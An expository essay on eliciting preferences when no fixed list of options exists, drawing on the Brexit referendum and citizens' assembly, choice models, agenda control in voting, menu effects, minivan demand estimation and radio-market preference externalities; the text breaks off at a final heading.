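# Finding out what people want when no list of options is given in advance: methods and limits

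## Preferences, menus and ways of asking

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want. Most procedures offer people a few options and record which one each person chooses. For example, the United Kingdom held a referendum on its membership of the European Union on 23 June 2016, using a question that Parliament had written into the *European Union Referendum Act 2015*. Voters could mark either "Remain a member of the European Union" or "Leave the European Union". About 52% of the valid votes were for Leave.

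A country that leaves the Union can stay in its Single Market, which requires free movement of workers, trade with the Union under no special agreement, or choose an arrangement in between. The ballot had no option for voters who wanted to leave the political institutions but stay in the market, or for those who would have stayed in the Union on looser terms. About 25,000 people handed in blank or invalid papers, which don't show what they would have preferred. The government made the choice simple deliberately, and promised people "a very simple choice" when it announced the legislation in *Government publishes EU Referendum Bill* (2015).

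*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses the Brexit referendum to illustrate a general limit of voting. Voters could not choose intermediate options because nobody had specified them, even though those options might have had much more support. The referendum result cannot settle whether they did. A later survey experiment, *Where is the EU–UK relationship heading*, found that British citizens overall mostly backed a softer relationship, in which the UK applies EU regulatory standards in return for more access to the Single Market. Leave voters most often backed a much harder one. These findings are consistent with an intermediate option being popular, but respondents were again choosing from options written for them, this time by the researchers.

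### Who writes the list

Many systems besides referendums have the same structure, in which somebody lists the options, people choose among them, and a rule adds up the choices. In a supermarket, the store's buyer decides what to stock, shoppers choose from it, and sales totals determine what the store reorders. In a search engine or video app, software selects the items to display, users click on some, and a formula turns the clicks into the next ranking. Companies that train chatbots do something similar when they show a person two answers and ask which is better.

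A *menu* is the set of options that someone else selects and presents to a person before the person answers. An *unlisted option* is one that could have been on the menu but is not.

The records of the Citizens' Assembly on Brexit show how much a result can depend on the menu of options. The assembly brought together fifty randomly selected voters over two weekends in Manchester in autumn 2017. *A Considered Public Voice on Brexit* (Renwick, Allan and colleagues, 2017) reports how they ranked four options for trade with the EU. Because the members ranked all four, the organisers could recount the same fifty ballot papers with some options removed.

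| Options counted | Stay in Single Market | Comprehensive trade deal | Limited trade deal | No trade deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 14 | 14 | 19 | 3 |
| Without the comprehensive deal | 19 | – | 27 | 4 |
| Without either deal | 31 | – | – | 19 |

The limited deal received the most first preferences. When the organisers also gave points for lower preferences, the comprehensive deal won by 103 points to 98. Removing the comprehensive deal from the list gives the limited deal an outright majority, and removing both deals gives the Single Market an easy win, although only 14 people ranked it first. All these results come from the same rankings, with different options included or a different counting rule.

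The 2016 referendum collected no rankings, so its ballots can't be recounted this way. Even with rankings, a recount can only remove options. We can't tell from those fifty ballot papers how much support there was for a fifth trade option that wasn't on them.

### Preferences and choices

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to a person, and comparative because it evaluates one thing against another, whereas "good" or "desired" describes a single item. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, argues that in economics a preference should also be *total*, meaning that it takes in everything the person considers relevant. On this view, a shopper who likes the taste of one coffee better but buys another because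 of its price prefers the one they buy.

People need not have a preference between every pair of things. Someone who knows which of five objects she likes best has no reason to rank the other four, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. There may be only one way to fill such a gap after more information or reflection, or there may be several. Some gaps may never be filled. For example, a person may be unable to say whether losing the pyramids would be worse than losing the giant panda. These gaps are a problem when asking about unlisted options, since many people will never have compared them with anything. Some psychologists also think that being asked is what forms the preference.

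A *stated preference* is what a person says they want, and a *revealed preference* is what an observer infers from the person's choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice, with no reference to mental states. Economists have largely not followed him. Hausman calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable", though critics including Erik Angner, Francesco Guala and Johanna Thoma have challenged his account. The dispute matters for options that have never been on a menu, because if a preference is only a pattern of actual choices, there is little to say about what people want among things nobody has offered them. If a preference is instead an evaluation in someone's head, choices are evidence of it, but they can mislead.

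Choices can mislead an observer who is wrong about the *choice set*, the options a person could in fact have chosen. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give an invented example. A supermarket stocks two packs of peanuts, an expensive one in flashy packaging and a cheap one that looks dull but contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot watching the purchase assumes that the shopper considered both packs, and concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The cheap pack was on the menu but effectively outside the choice set, because the shopper didn't notice it. The observer could correct this mistake by learning what the shopper saw. An unlisted option is a harder problem, because the choice would reveal nothing about it even if the shopper noticed everything on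 the menu and the observer knew that.

The obvious remedy is to ask people what they want. In *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2016) note that economists have no other way to value changes outside the range of current markets or observed conditions. But asking does not always remove the menu. In much of the work they review, survey respondents choose between two or more alternatives that a researcher has written.

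### Three ways beyond a fixed list

*Open-ended elicitation* means asking people to answer in their own words, without a list of options. A pollster in June 2016 could have asked "What relationship do you want the UK to have with the EU?" and left a blank space. Someone might have written "keep the trade, control our own laws", which voters could not express on the referendum ballot. The answer depends on what comes to mind at that moment, and the respondent learns nothing from giving it.

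*Deliberative elicitation* means asking people for their view after they have learned about an issue and discussed it with others, as the Citizens' Assembly did. Its organisers had drafted a list of options for migration policy. At the first weekend, members learned from expert speakers that Single Market rules give EU citizens no unconditional right to live in the UK, and that the UK made little attempt to remove those without a right to stay. Members were interested in this, so the organisers added the option of keeping free movement but making full use of the available controls. It won 26 of the 50 first preferences. The organisers acknowledge that the membership leaned slightly towards permissive views on immigration, so this bare majority is weak evidence of opinion across the country. It does show that the most popular option can be one that was missing from the first draft of the list.

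The organisers still decided which options members could vote on. They had kept the question of whether to leave off the agenda, and for the final vote they drew up six packages that combined trade with migration. None of the six paired a comprehensive trade deal with continued free movement because, as Renwick and colleagues explain, that combination had received no significant attention before. Members who wanted both had to give one up, even though the comprehensive deal had led the trade vote once lower preferences were counted and free movement with controls had won the migration vote.

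In *generative elicitation*, a person or program writes new questions or options during the process. This is usually done by a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can produce text of its own. Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents to write about their views on abortion policy in their own words, then used a language model to write new statements and predict how much each participant would agree with them. The process ended with five statements that together were meant to represent the whole range of opinion, and these did not have to be statements that any participant had written.

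Real exercises mix these. At the assembly, tables of members wrote their own endings to the sentence "The UK's trade policy after Brexit should…", and everyone then voted on the collected endings. Avoiding a hard border with Ireland came in the top six, although opinion polls tended not to find that many people cared about it. Renwick and colleagues think this may show priorities evolving as people learn, but the item may also have ranked high because members were free to write it down. Members both learned about the subject and wrote their own answers, so the results can't separate the two explanations.

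### Checking an answer nobody can observe

Researchers cannot check a measure of someone's preferences against a known standard, the way they could check a kitchen scale with a one-kilogram weight. *The Reliability of Willingness-to-Pay Responses in the Contingent Valuation Method* describes preferences as a "latent (or unobservable) variable". If the same person gives different answers to a blank box and a list of options, no independent measurement can show which answer is right. Researchers instead use four substitute tests, and each has a flaw.

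One way to test whether a method has found out what someone wants is to see whether it predicts what they do when they later face a real choice. Johnston and colleagues recount an early attempt from 1979, in which the economists Richard Bishop and Thomas Heberlein compared the prices at which goose hunters said they would sell a hunting permit with how hunters responded to actual cash offers. The stated prices were about 60% too high. Economists call this kind of gap hypothetical bias. An easier variant is the *held-out test*, where researchers keep back some of a person's answers and see how well the method predicts them. But later choices are also made from menus, so if a method correctly detects a wish for an unlisted option, nobody can confirm it this way until someone offers that option.

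Another test is to show people the result and ask whether it is what they meant. Fish and colleagues did a version of this with a new sample of 100 US residents. They matched each person to one of the five abortion statements, and 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is a more direct test than a forecast, since each person is the authority on their own view. But people can approve a statement out of politeness or because it is fluently written. Someone who endorses a statement might also have preferred a different one that nobody wrote.

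Stability over time is simpler to check. Researchers ask the same people again after some weeks, and if the answers vary widely when nothing relevant has happened, the method was picking up noise. Steady answers don't prove that the method works, since a person can misread a question the same way twice. With deliberation, changing people's minds may be the purpose, so it is more useful to compare their views at the end with their views some months later.

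Last, if two methods with different weaknesses give the same answer, it is less likely that a weakness of either one produced it. But two methods can agree with each other and still differ from a third, as happened with the goose hunters. Their stated willingness to pay for a permit was close to a revealed-preference estimate based on what hunters spend to travel to the hunt. Both figures were well below the cash that hunters actually wanted before they would give up a permit. That doesn't prove both methods wrong, because people often demand more to give a thing up than they would pay to get it.

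### What it costs to ask

Menus are popular largely because they are quick and easy to answer. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* (2021) notes that in online surveys, picking from a list is much easier and quicker than composing an answer. Deliberation takes far more time and effort. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, the Brexit assembly lasted around 28 hours, which comes to about 1,400 hours across its fifty members, not counting the speakers' and facilitators' time. Members were also paid £200 each per weekend, about £20,000 in total, on top of hotels and travel.

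Some people skip questions that take a lot of effort to answer. On its panel of US adults, Pew Research Center finds that non-response to open-ended questions ranges from 3% to just over 50%. Rates near the top of that range are a serious problem because, although an open question can give a fuller picture of the people who answer it, those who skip it may want different things.

Free-text answers also take more work to analyse than ticked boxes, because someone has to read them and decide which ones mean the same thing. The assembly's organisers compiled the tables' suggestions from the first weekend and removed duplicates, and deciding what counted as a duplicate gave them a small role in writing the menu. A language model can read the answers quickly, but researchers then have to check the model. Fish and colleagues ran separate experiments to test whether theirs accurately predicted people's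 agreement.

The hardest drawback to measure is a method's influence on the answer. A list reminds people of options they would not have thought of and steers them away from others. Discussion exposes them to whichever speakers the organisers invited. When the assembly voted on what members most valued about their country, Renwick and colleagues thought it would be surprising if the Brexit setting had not affected the result. If a language model writes the options, people may adopt wording they would not have come up with themselves.

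Open-ended questions can let respondents answer strategically. Johnston and colleagues object to the classic open-ended price question, "what is the most you would pay?", because it is not *incentive compatible*, meaning that respondents do not always do best by telling the truth. Someone who badly wants a wetland protected, and doubts that the bill will ever arrive, can write down an enormous sum. A yes-or-no vote on a fixed price gives that person less room to exaggerate, provided that respondents believe the result could influence the decision and that they would really have to pay.

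## Theory: what choices from a fixed list can show

To get from a record of choices to a preference, an observer needs a model of how people choose. The standard one gives each option c a value r(c), meaning how much the person likes it. If the person chooses from a set of options C, the probability of picking c is

P(c | C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where the sum covers every option c′ in C. The exponentials turn all the values into positive numbers, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter β describes how closely choices follow values. With β at 0 the person picks at random, and with a very large β the person nearly always picks the best option. Freedman and colleagues use this formula to work out what people want from what they do, and companies that train chatbots on human comparisons usually fit its two-option version.

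Dividing one option's probability by another's makes the sum cancel, which leaves exp(β(r(a) − r(b))). Choices therefore depend only on differences between values, so adding 10 to every value has no observable effect. Doubling every value and halving β also has no effect, so researchers often set β to 1.

An unlisted option also has a value, but the formula doesn't include it, so any value would fit the recorded choices equally well. Collecting more choices from the same list would only make the estimated differences between the listed options more precise.

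### Inference from shared features

To infer anything about an unlisted option, an observer has to assume some connection between it and the listed ones. A common assumption is that people value options for their features, and that listed and unlisted options share those features. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe a simple version in which an option's value is a weighted sum of its features. The observer estimates the weights from choices among the listed options and applies them to the new one.

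Suppose an app's value is w1 × speed + w2 × privacy, with β = 1. App A scores 3 for speed and 1 for privacy, app B scores 1 for both, and 88% of users choose A. A's value is 3w1 + w2 and B's is w1 + w2, so A leads by 2w1. The formula gives A 88% of the choices when that lead is ln(0.88/0.12), which is about 2, so w1 is about 1. Because the two apps have the same privacy score, w2 cancels, and these choices can't show whether users care about privacy a great deal or not at all.

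Now suppose a developer is thinking of building app C, which would score 1 for speed and 3 for privacy. Its lead over A would be 2w2 − 2w1, or about 2w2 − 2.

| Privacy weight w2 | Users choosing A over B | Users who would choose C over A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 88% |

The middle column is the developer's entire evidence, and it is the same in every row.

The developer could solve this without building C, by adding an app D that scores 1 for speed and 2 for privacy. D differs from B only in privacy, so the developer can estimate w2 from how users split between them. If 73% choose D over B, then w2 is about 1, and the developer can predict that users would split evenly between C and A. In general, the observer can compare an unlisted option with a listed one if the feature gap between them is a combination of feature gaps within the list. The gap from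 A to C is (−2, 2), which is not a multiple of (2, 0), the gap between A and B. Adding D provides the gap (0, 1), and subtracting (2, 0) from twice (0, 1) gives (−2, 2). If the features always vary together, the observer can't separate their weights. With only A and D on the list, for example, the developer would learn 2w1 − w2 but neither weight separately.

All of this assumes that the weighted sum is correct. The prediction for C assumes that going from 2 to 3 on privacy is worth as much as going from 1 to 2, although nobody has chosen an app that scores 3. The sum also leaves out any feature that no listed app has, such as working offline. Even for the listed options, it can be wrong. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a model of this type, fitted to everyone's comparisons, can rank one option above another when everyone prefers the second. This can happen because the same weights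 have to fit all the comparisons at once, and fitting the others well can outweigh getting the unanimous one right.

The example also treats all users as identical. Suppose that 55% of choices between two options X and Y go to X. Everyone might value X more by 0.2, or three quarters of people might value X more by 1 while the rest value Y more by 5. The formula gives 55% in both cases, but in the second, the average value is higher for Y by 0.5. Halpern and colleagues explain that pooled comparisons generally can't distinguish such populations. Asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can separate them, under some conditions on how preferences vary. That would help an observer learn how strongly people feel about X and Y, but it wouldn't reveal anything about a Z that shares no features with them.

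### When the observer assumes the wrong choice set

The formula also requires the correct choice set C. In the peanuts example, the true choice set held only the pack the shopper noticed. The probability of choosing it was 1 whatever the shopper liked, so the purchase contained no information about preferences. The robot wrongly included both packs in the sum.

Freedman and colleagues sort such errors into five classes, according to how the robot's assumed set of options differs from the real one and whether the person could have picked the option that was best for them across both sets.

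| Class | Could the person pick the best option? | Error in the robot's assumed set | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds options the person didn't have | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Both | 2.059 |

B1 can't occur here, because a robot that only leaves options out never assumes a best option that the person lacked. The peanuts are a case of B2, because the cheap pack was the better buy and only the robot had it on its list.

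The losses come from simulations by Freedman and colleagues on four 20-by-20 grids, with lava on some squares and a goal in the bottom right corner. A simulated person, who knew how much weight to give lava and time, picked the best path from their own choice set. The robot estimated those weights from the path twice, once using the person's real choice set and once using a wrong one, and planned a route from each estimate. The loss is how much worse the second route was by the person's true values, so it is negative when the wrong assumption happened to help. The researchers ran 24 cases in each class.

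In every class the median loss was zero, so a wrong choice set often made no difference to the route. The high average loss for B3 comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a loss of 24.7. The effect on the robot's confidence was more consistent. The robot tended to be too sure of its estimate in classes A1 and A3, and not sure enough in A2 and B2.

The researchers acknowledge that the random choice sets in these runs aren't realistic, so they also tested a bias that a real person might have. In a fifth grid, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people tend to assume a goal is meant to be reached. The robot also considered a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The best path the person considered was long and crossed some lava. The robot inferred that the person had rejected the lava-free path, which the person had never considered, and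 its estimate was badly wrong, with a loss of 0.666.

Classes A1 and A2 have equal and opposite losses, which Freedman and colleagues explain with a theorem. They prove that the expected loss is zero if the person makes the same choice from set X as from set Y, and if the chance that the person has X while the robot assumes Y equals the chance of the reverse. Swapping the sets then turns any loss into an equal gain, so losses and gains cancel over many cases.

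This is reassuring only for missing options that nobody would have picked. The shopper would presumably have bought the cheap pack if they had noticed it, which breaks the condition that the choice stays the same. The theorem doesn't cover the unlisted options that matter most, which are those people would have preferred to everything on the menu.

At worst, the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants. In one simulated case, the person had two terrible paths to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed the options were that path and several shorter ones with less lava, and left out the path the person had turned down. Of the paths on the robot's list, the person seemed to have picked the longest one with the most lava, so the robot concluded that the person liked long routes and lava. The same could happen with the apps. An employee whose work phone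 allows only two apps, scoring (1, 1) and (0, 0), installs the first. An observer who thinks she could also have had A or C, but doesn't know about the (0, 0) app, will conclude that she dislikes speed and privacy.

This can happen only in class B3, where the robot both adds options the person lacked and omits the ones they rejected. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot should err on the side of assuming a large choice set, which makes it less likely to omit a rejected option. This is sensible up to a point, but the peanuts error came from assuming too large a set. Finding out what the person actually saw, when possible, is better than guessing in either direction.

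### The power of whoever writes the list

Even if an observer has the right choice set, whoever picked the options may have done so to get a particular result. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a body that alone can put a spending proposal to voters, who can only accept it or fall back on the status quo.

Suppose a town will spend 2 million on its schools if a proposal fails. The median voter, with as many voters wanting more as wanting less, would like 5 million, and the school board would like 9. Each voter prefers whichever figure is closer to their own ideal. The status quo is 3 away from the median voter's ideal, so the median voter will accept anything up to 3 above it, which is 8. Everyone who wants more than 5 will accept 8 as well, which makes a majority. The board can't get 9, so it proposes 8, and wins. (Romer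 and Rosenthal count an indifferent voter as a yes.)

| Spending if the proposal fails | Most the median voter will accept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The worse the status quo is for voters, the more the board can get. If the status quo were zero, voters would approve the board's full 9 million. Romer and Rosenthal apply this to "zero-base" budgeting, a reform then before Congress that would have made programmes periodically justify their whole budget, starting from zero. The reform was meant to cut waste, but an agency that controls the proposal could get a larger budget under it, because legislators would be comparing its request with no programme at all.

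The vote shows only that the median voter's ideal is at least 5 million, the midpoint between 2 and 8. That ideal could be 5 or 20, so someone who saw only the result couldn't conclude that the town wanted to spend 8 million. If anyone in the town had been able to add a proposal for 5 million, it would have beaten both 2 and 8.

Romer and Rosenthal also proposed a test using Oregon, where school districts had to hold a vote to spend more than a legal limit. The limit depended on what the district had spent in 1916, so it varied widely for reasons that had little to do with current voters, and in many districts it was zero. If boards have the power the model gives them, districts with a low limit should spend more than similar districts with a high one, whereas the limit should make no difference if voters get what the median voter wants. Romer and Rosenthal were still developing the test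 in 1978.

Voters may also be unsure what they want, and a proposer can take advantage of that. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) shows that when a voter's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the outcome and their ideal, a voter who is unsure of their ideal acts as if it were at its expected value. In the school example, a board that raised the median voter's estimate of their ideal from 5 to 5.5 would raise the highest acceptable figure from 8 to 9 and get everything it wanted.

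A proposer can offer a longer list without giving up any power. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020), a proposer who doesn't know what the other side will accept offers it several options. Suppose a single official can veto a school board's budget, and the board knows the official's ideal is either 4 or 8. If the board offers only 9, an official at 4 will veto it. If it offers 6 and 9, an official at 4 will accept 6 and an official at 8 will take 9. The official now has a real choice, but the board has left 4 and 8 off the list because the official would have taken them.

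### Reaching almost any result by majority vote

On a single scale such as spending, the median voter's ideal beats every other proposal, which limits what a clever sequence of votes can do. The limit usually disappears when the options differ in two or more ways, for example in how much to spend and where to spend it. A simple case from Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, shows how. Three voters rank four policies from best to worst:

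| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | z, w, x, y |
| 2 | x, y, z, w |
| 3 | y, z, w, x |

The current policy is z, and the chair, who decides what comes to a vote, wants w. All three voters prefer z to w, so w would lose a direct vote unanimously. Instead the chair first proposes y, which beats z with the support of voters 2 and 3. Then x beats y with the support of 1 and 2, and w beats x with the support of 1 and 3. In each vote, a majority chooses the policy it prefers, but all three voters like the final policy less than the original one.

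*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) showed that this is the normal situation when policies differ in two or more dimensions and voters prefer whatever is closer to their ideal. Unless some policy can't lose a majority vote to any other, which almost never happens, a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to almost any pair of policies under much weaker assumptions, namely that voters' preferences are continuous and no two voters have locally identical ones. The chain can end at policies that everyone likes less than some alternative, as in the example.

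Such a chain works only if the chair knows everyone's preferences and can hold as many votes as it takes, and if voters treat each vote as if it were the last. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, also show that moving policy towards the centre of opinion takes at most two votes, while moving it outwards can take very many. They measure how far opinion is from having an unbeatable centre by the radius r of a circle they call the yolk. Each vote can move policy at most 2r further from the centre, so if r is 0.1, moving 4 units outwards takes at least 20 votes, with proposals that swing wildly from one side to the other. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small in most real electorates. Ordinary parliamentary rules also often require the status quo to come last in the voting, and then the chair can't get any policy that would lose to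 it.

Voters who think ahead offer less protection than they once seemed to. They can hold the chair in the example to x if the chair has to announce the whole sequence in advance. But Ali and colleagues find that a chair who picks each proposal after seeing the last result can still get w in three rounds. Voters 1 and 3 foresee that rejecting y would eventually lead to x, and both prefer w to x, so they accept y. The result holds whenever, for each policy other than the chair's favourite, there is some alternative that both the chair and a majority prefer. In the standard model, this condition is almost always met with three or more dimensions. The result also requires a fixed last round, because the chair loses much of this power if voters can keep reopening the question indefinitely.

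Sometimes the options are people, who can withdraw. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, looked for voting rules under which a candidate whom every voter ranks first always wins and no losing candidate can change the winner by withdrawing. With three or more candidates, the only such rules are dictatorships, in which one voter's favourite always wins.

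Dutta and colleagues illustrate this with three voters who rank the candidates a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. The voters choose between a and b, and the winner then faces c. The first voter likes a best but knows that a would lose to c, and so votes for b, who wins. If c drops out, a beats b. A candidate c who prefers a to b should therefore withdraw, even though c loses either way. The theorem implies that every voting rule except dictatorship allows this in some elections, though not necessarily in all. This matters for learning preferences from results, because the winner can depend on who decided not to stand.

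### When adding an option changes the others

The theory so far assumes that each option's value stays the same whatever else is on the list. In the formula at the start of this section, for example, the ratio between two options' probabilities doesn't depend on any third option. That assumption seems wrong in some cases. Suppose the developer lists app A twice under different names. The formula predicts that the copies will get 47% each and that B will fall from 12% to 6%. But someone who preferred B to A has no reason to switch to an identical copy of A. Halpern and colleagues discuss the reverse problem, in which near-copies on the list distort the values that an observer estimates from people's choices.

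The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that people can have good reasons to rank two options differently when a third is added. For example, a dinner guest politely leaves an apple in the bowl because it is the last one, but would have taken it if there had been another. The guest's behavior is reasonable, but it fails a standard test of rational choice, which requires that if you pick something from a long list, you also pick it from a shorter list that contains it.

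In another of Sen's examples, the menu changes what a person believes. Someone who would happily have tea at the home of a distant acquaintance might leave if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The tea is the same, but the guest has learned something about the host from the offer of cocaine.

Suppose that 90 of 100 guests leave the apple when there is only one, and that 90 of 100 take an apple when there are two, choosing each equally often. With β = 1, the first result puts the value of an apple 2.2 below that of taking nothing, and the second puts it 1.5 above. No single value fits both results. More data from either menu would only make the observer more confident in a value that wrongly predicts choices from the other.

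One reply is that the observer has described the options badly. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" are different options, and a guest can consistently prefer taking nothing to taking the last apple, but prefer taking an apple to taking nothing when one would be left. This fits the idea that a preference reflects everything the person considers relevant, including manners. In the numerical example, this means adding a feature for "leaves none for anyone else" with a weight of about −3.7, so that one set of weights explains both results.

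The reply works for the guest, but it needs a limit. If an observer may treat every option as new whenever the menu changes, no behaviour could count as inconsistent, and the observer could infer nothing from choices on one menu about choices on another. The new description has to refer to something the person would recognise as a reason, such as leaving fruit for others. Choices alone don't show which differences between menus matter in this way, so the observer has to find that out by other means, most obviously by asking.

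Sen's examples rule out a single ranking of apples, tea and apps that an observer could infer from one menu and apply to the next. They don't show that people have no stable preferences, since the guest's liking for apples and dislike of being rude may both be stable. Any guarantee meant to hold over all possible options needs either an assumption that adding an option doesn't change how people view the others, or an account of how those views change.

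The developer in the app example could have this problem too. Some users may have chosen A over B without thinking about privacy, because neither app offered much of it. If C is added to the list with a privacy score of 3, they may start to wonder what A does with their data. Some might then prefer B to A if they trust its maker more. The 88% figure, which seemed to be the one solid finding, would then no longer hold.

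## Sales and click records: choices among what was offered

Economists estimate demand from sales using extended versions of the choice formula in the previous section, with price as one of the features. Changes in the list of products are especially informative. Petrin (2002), in *Quantifying the Benefits of New Products*, imagines a market with two roomy cars and one cramped one, each with a third of sales. If one roomy car disappears and the other's share rises to two thirds, the missing car's buyers evidently cared about space. If the two remaining cars each get half of sales, there is no sign that they did.

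Prices make it harder to infer what people want from what they buy. A car may sell well at a high price because it is good in ways the data don't record, such as comfort. An economist who overlooks this will underestimate how much buyers care about price. The usual correction uses things that affect a car's price but not how much people like it, such as the cost of making it. In Petrin's data, this correction nearly doubled the estimated sensitivity to price.

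A product that nobody sells has no sales figures from which to estimate demand. In the early 1970s, Ford considered a boxy family vehicle called the Mini/Max but dropped the idea because managers worried that it would take sales from the company's station wagons. Chrysler launched a minivan, the Dodge Caravan, in 1984 and sold 170,000 in the first year. By 1993, minivans made up 9.9% of new vehicles sold in the United States, and station wagons had fallen from 10.3% to 3.0%, as Ford's managers had feared.

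Sales before 1984 showed little sign of this. Station wagons took just over 10% of the market every year from 1981 to 1983. Many of those buyers probably wanted a roomy family vehicle and bought the closest thing available, though their purchases look like a steady taste for station wagons. An economist in 1983 could have tried to predict demand for minivans from the features they share with wagons and vans, as the developer did with app C. But in Petrin's model, minivans also have a value of their own beyond their size, engine and price, and that value varies with family size. Sales from before minivans existed can't show how large it is.

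### Valuing the minivan after its launch

Petrin used US vehicle sales between 1981 and 1993, combined with a survey of who bought what, to estimate what the minivan was worth to consumers. Households that bought minivans, for example, averaged 3.86 members, compared with 2.58 for all households. Petrin removed minivans from the model, recalculated what other vehicles would have cost without the competition, and worked out how much money each household would need to be as well off as it was with minivans on sale. The estimated amount depended heavily on the model.

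| Model | Average gain per minivan buyer in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Basic choice formula | $13,652 |
| With the correction for prices | $7,414 |
| Also lets households differ in which features they like | $3,171 |
| Also uses the survey of buyers | $1,247 |

The average minivan cost $8,722, so the basic formula implies that buyers would have paid over $22,000 for one. Petrin finds this implausible, given how many cheaper vehicles they could have bought instead.

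The first two figures have very little to do with minivans. The formula assumes that each person has a random liking for every product, unrelated to its features, so a new product adds a new random liking. If the product wins a small share s of the market, the formula puts the average household's gain at about s/α, where α is the weight on a price difference of $1,000. Only a share s of households buy the product, so the gain per buyer is about 1/α, whatever the product is. In the second model α is 0.13, so the gain per buyer is 1/0.13, or about $7,700. A copy of an existing car would have got the same figure if it had sold equally well.

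Petrin prefers the last model, in which $851 of the $1,247 comes from the minivan's features and only $396 from the random liking. In that model, consumers gained an estimated $2.8 billion in total from 1984 to 1988, in early-1980s dollars. About 43% of the first year's gain went to people who didn't buy a minivan, because the new competition lowered the prices of other cars.

Other methods make stronger assumptions. One, by the economist Robert Feenstra, assumes that the price at which nobody would buy a missing product is infinite. *Diewert on Estimating the Benefits of New Products* calls this "a rather high reservation price". A finite price is normally enough to stop everyone from buying, so this method may exaggerate what new products are worth.

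### Products that too few people want

Minivans eventually reached the market because millions of people wanted them. People with less common tastes may never get the product they want, because a company has to pay fixed costs such as design and shop rent however few people buy it.

*Preference Externalities* (Waldfogel, 1999) illustrates this with apples and bananas. Suppose a fruit shop sells only one kind of fruit and needs ten customers to survive. Five people will eat only apples, and five prefer bananas but will settle for apples. A banana shop would get only five customers, so an apple shop opens and serves all ten. Sales are 100% apples, although half the customers would rather have bananas. Now five more people move in who will eat only bananas. A banana shop can now attract ten customers, which leaves the apple shop with five. The apple shop closes, and the five who eat only apples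 buy nothing. Sales are now 100% bananas, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Waldfogel looked for the same pattern in 246 US radio markets in 1997. A radio station costs the same to run however many people listen, and black and white listeners had very different tastes. Formats with mostly black audiences attracted 61% of black listeners and about 3% of white ones. Across cities, an extra million black residents was associated with 6.9 more stations in these formats, and an extra million white residents with 0.6 fewer. The decrease might mean that a larger majority can crowd out a minority's stations, but the effect is small.

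In cities with no black-targeted radio stations, 17.3% of black residents were listening to the radio in an average quarter of an hour, all of them to white-targeted stations. In cities with four or more black-targeted stations, 18.3% were listening, but only a third of them chose white-targeted stations. Total listening was therefore similar, but there was a very large difference in what people listened to. The cities may differ in other ways, but this suggests that many black listeners in cities with no black-targeted stations chose white-targeted ones because what they would have preferred wasn't available.

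A small group would get fewer radio stations even from a planner who cared about everyone equally, because each station would serve fewer people. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, therefore calculated how much weight a planner would have to give each group's welfare to choose the stations that actually existed, and found that white listeners' welfare would have to count two to three times as much as black listeners'. Sales and audience figures reflect this weighting as well as people's tastes, so a small market share may mean that few people want something, or that those who want it can't get it.

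### Asking about products that aren't on sale

In *conjoint analysis*, a researcher invents products by combining features and asks people to choose between them. For example, respondents might choose between a car with two rows of seats for $9,000 and one with three rows for $11,000, then between other combinations. Suppose the researcher estimates from these choices that a third row has a weight of 0.9 and each extra $1,000 has a weight of −0.3. The third row is then worth about $3,000 to the average respondent, even if no car on the market has one.

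In real cars, size and price tend to rise together, but in a conjoint survey the researcher can pair a large car with a low price. But the researcher also decides which features to vary. Chrysler later helped keep its lead in minivans by adding a popular second sliding door. A conjoint study that varied only seats, price and engine size would not have shown that people wanted another door. Interviewing drivers beforehand could have led the researcher to include doors, but the researcher would then have learned of the demand from the interviews rather than the conjoint study.

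Researchers can also describe a whole product, or a public benefit such as cleaner water, and ask what people would pay for it. The answers depend on how researchers ask. In a 1990s experiment, Donald Green, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked visitors to a San Francisco science museum what they would give to protect 50,000 seabirds from oil spills. Visitors who simply named a figure offered $64 on average. Others first said whether they would give a particular amount, then named the most they would give.

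| Amount in the first question | Average maximum named afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | $64 |
| $5 | $20 |
| $400 | $143 |

The birds were the same in each case, so the suggested amount must have changed what people thought was reasonable. This is a problem for surveys that only ask people to accept or refuse a price, because the researcher has to suggest the figure, although the format does limit strategic exaggeration. Some people also say yes to be agreeable, and these surveys usually produce higher valuations than open questions. An open question avoids suggesting a number, but many people then have to make one up on the spot.

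### Getting ideas from users

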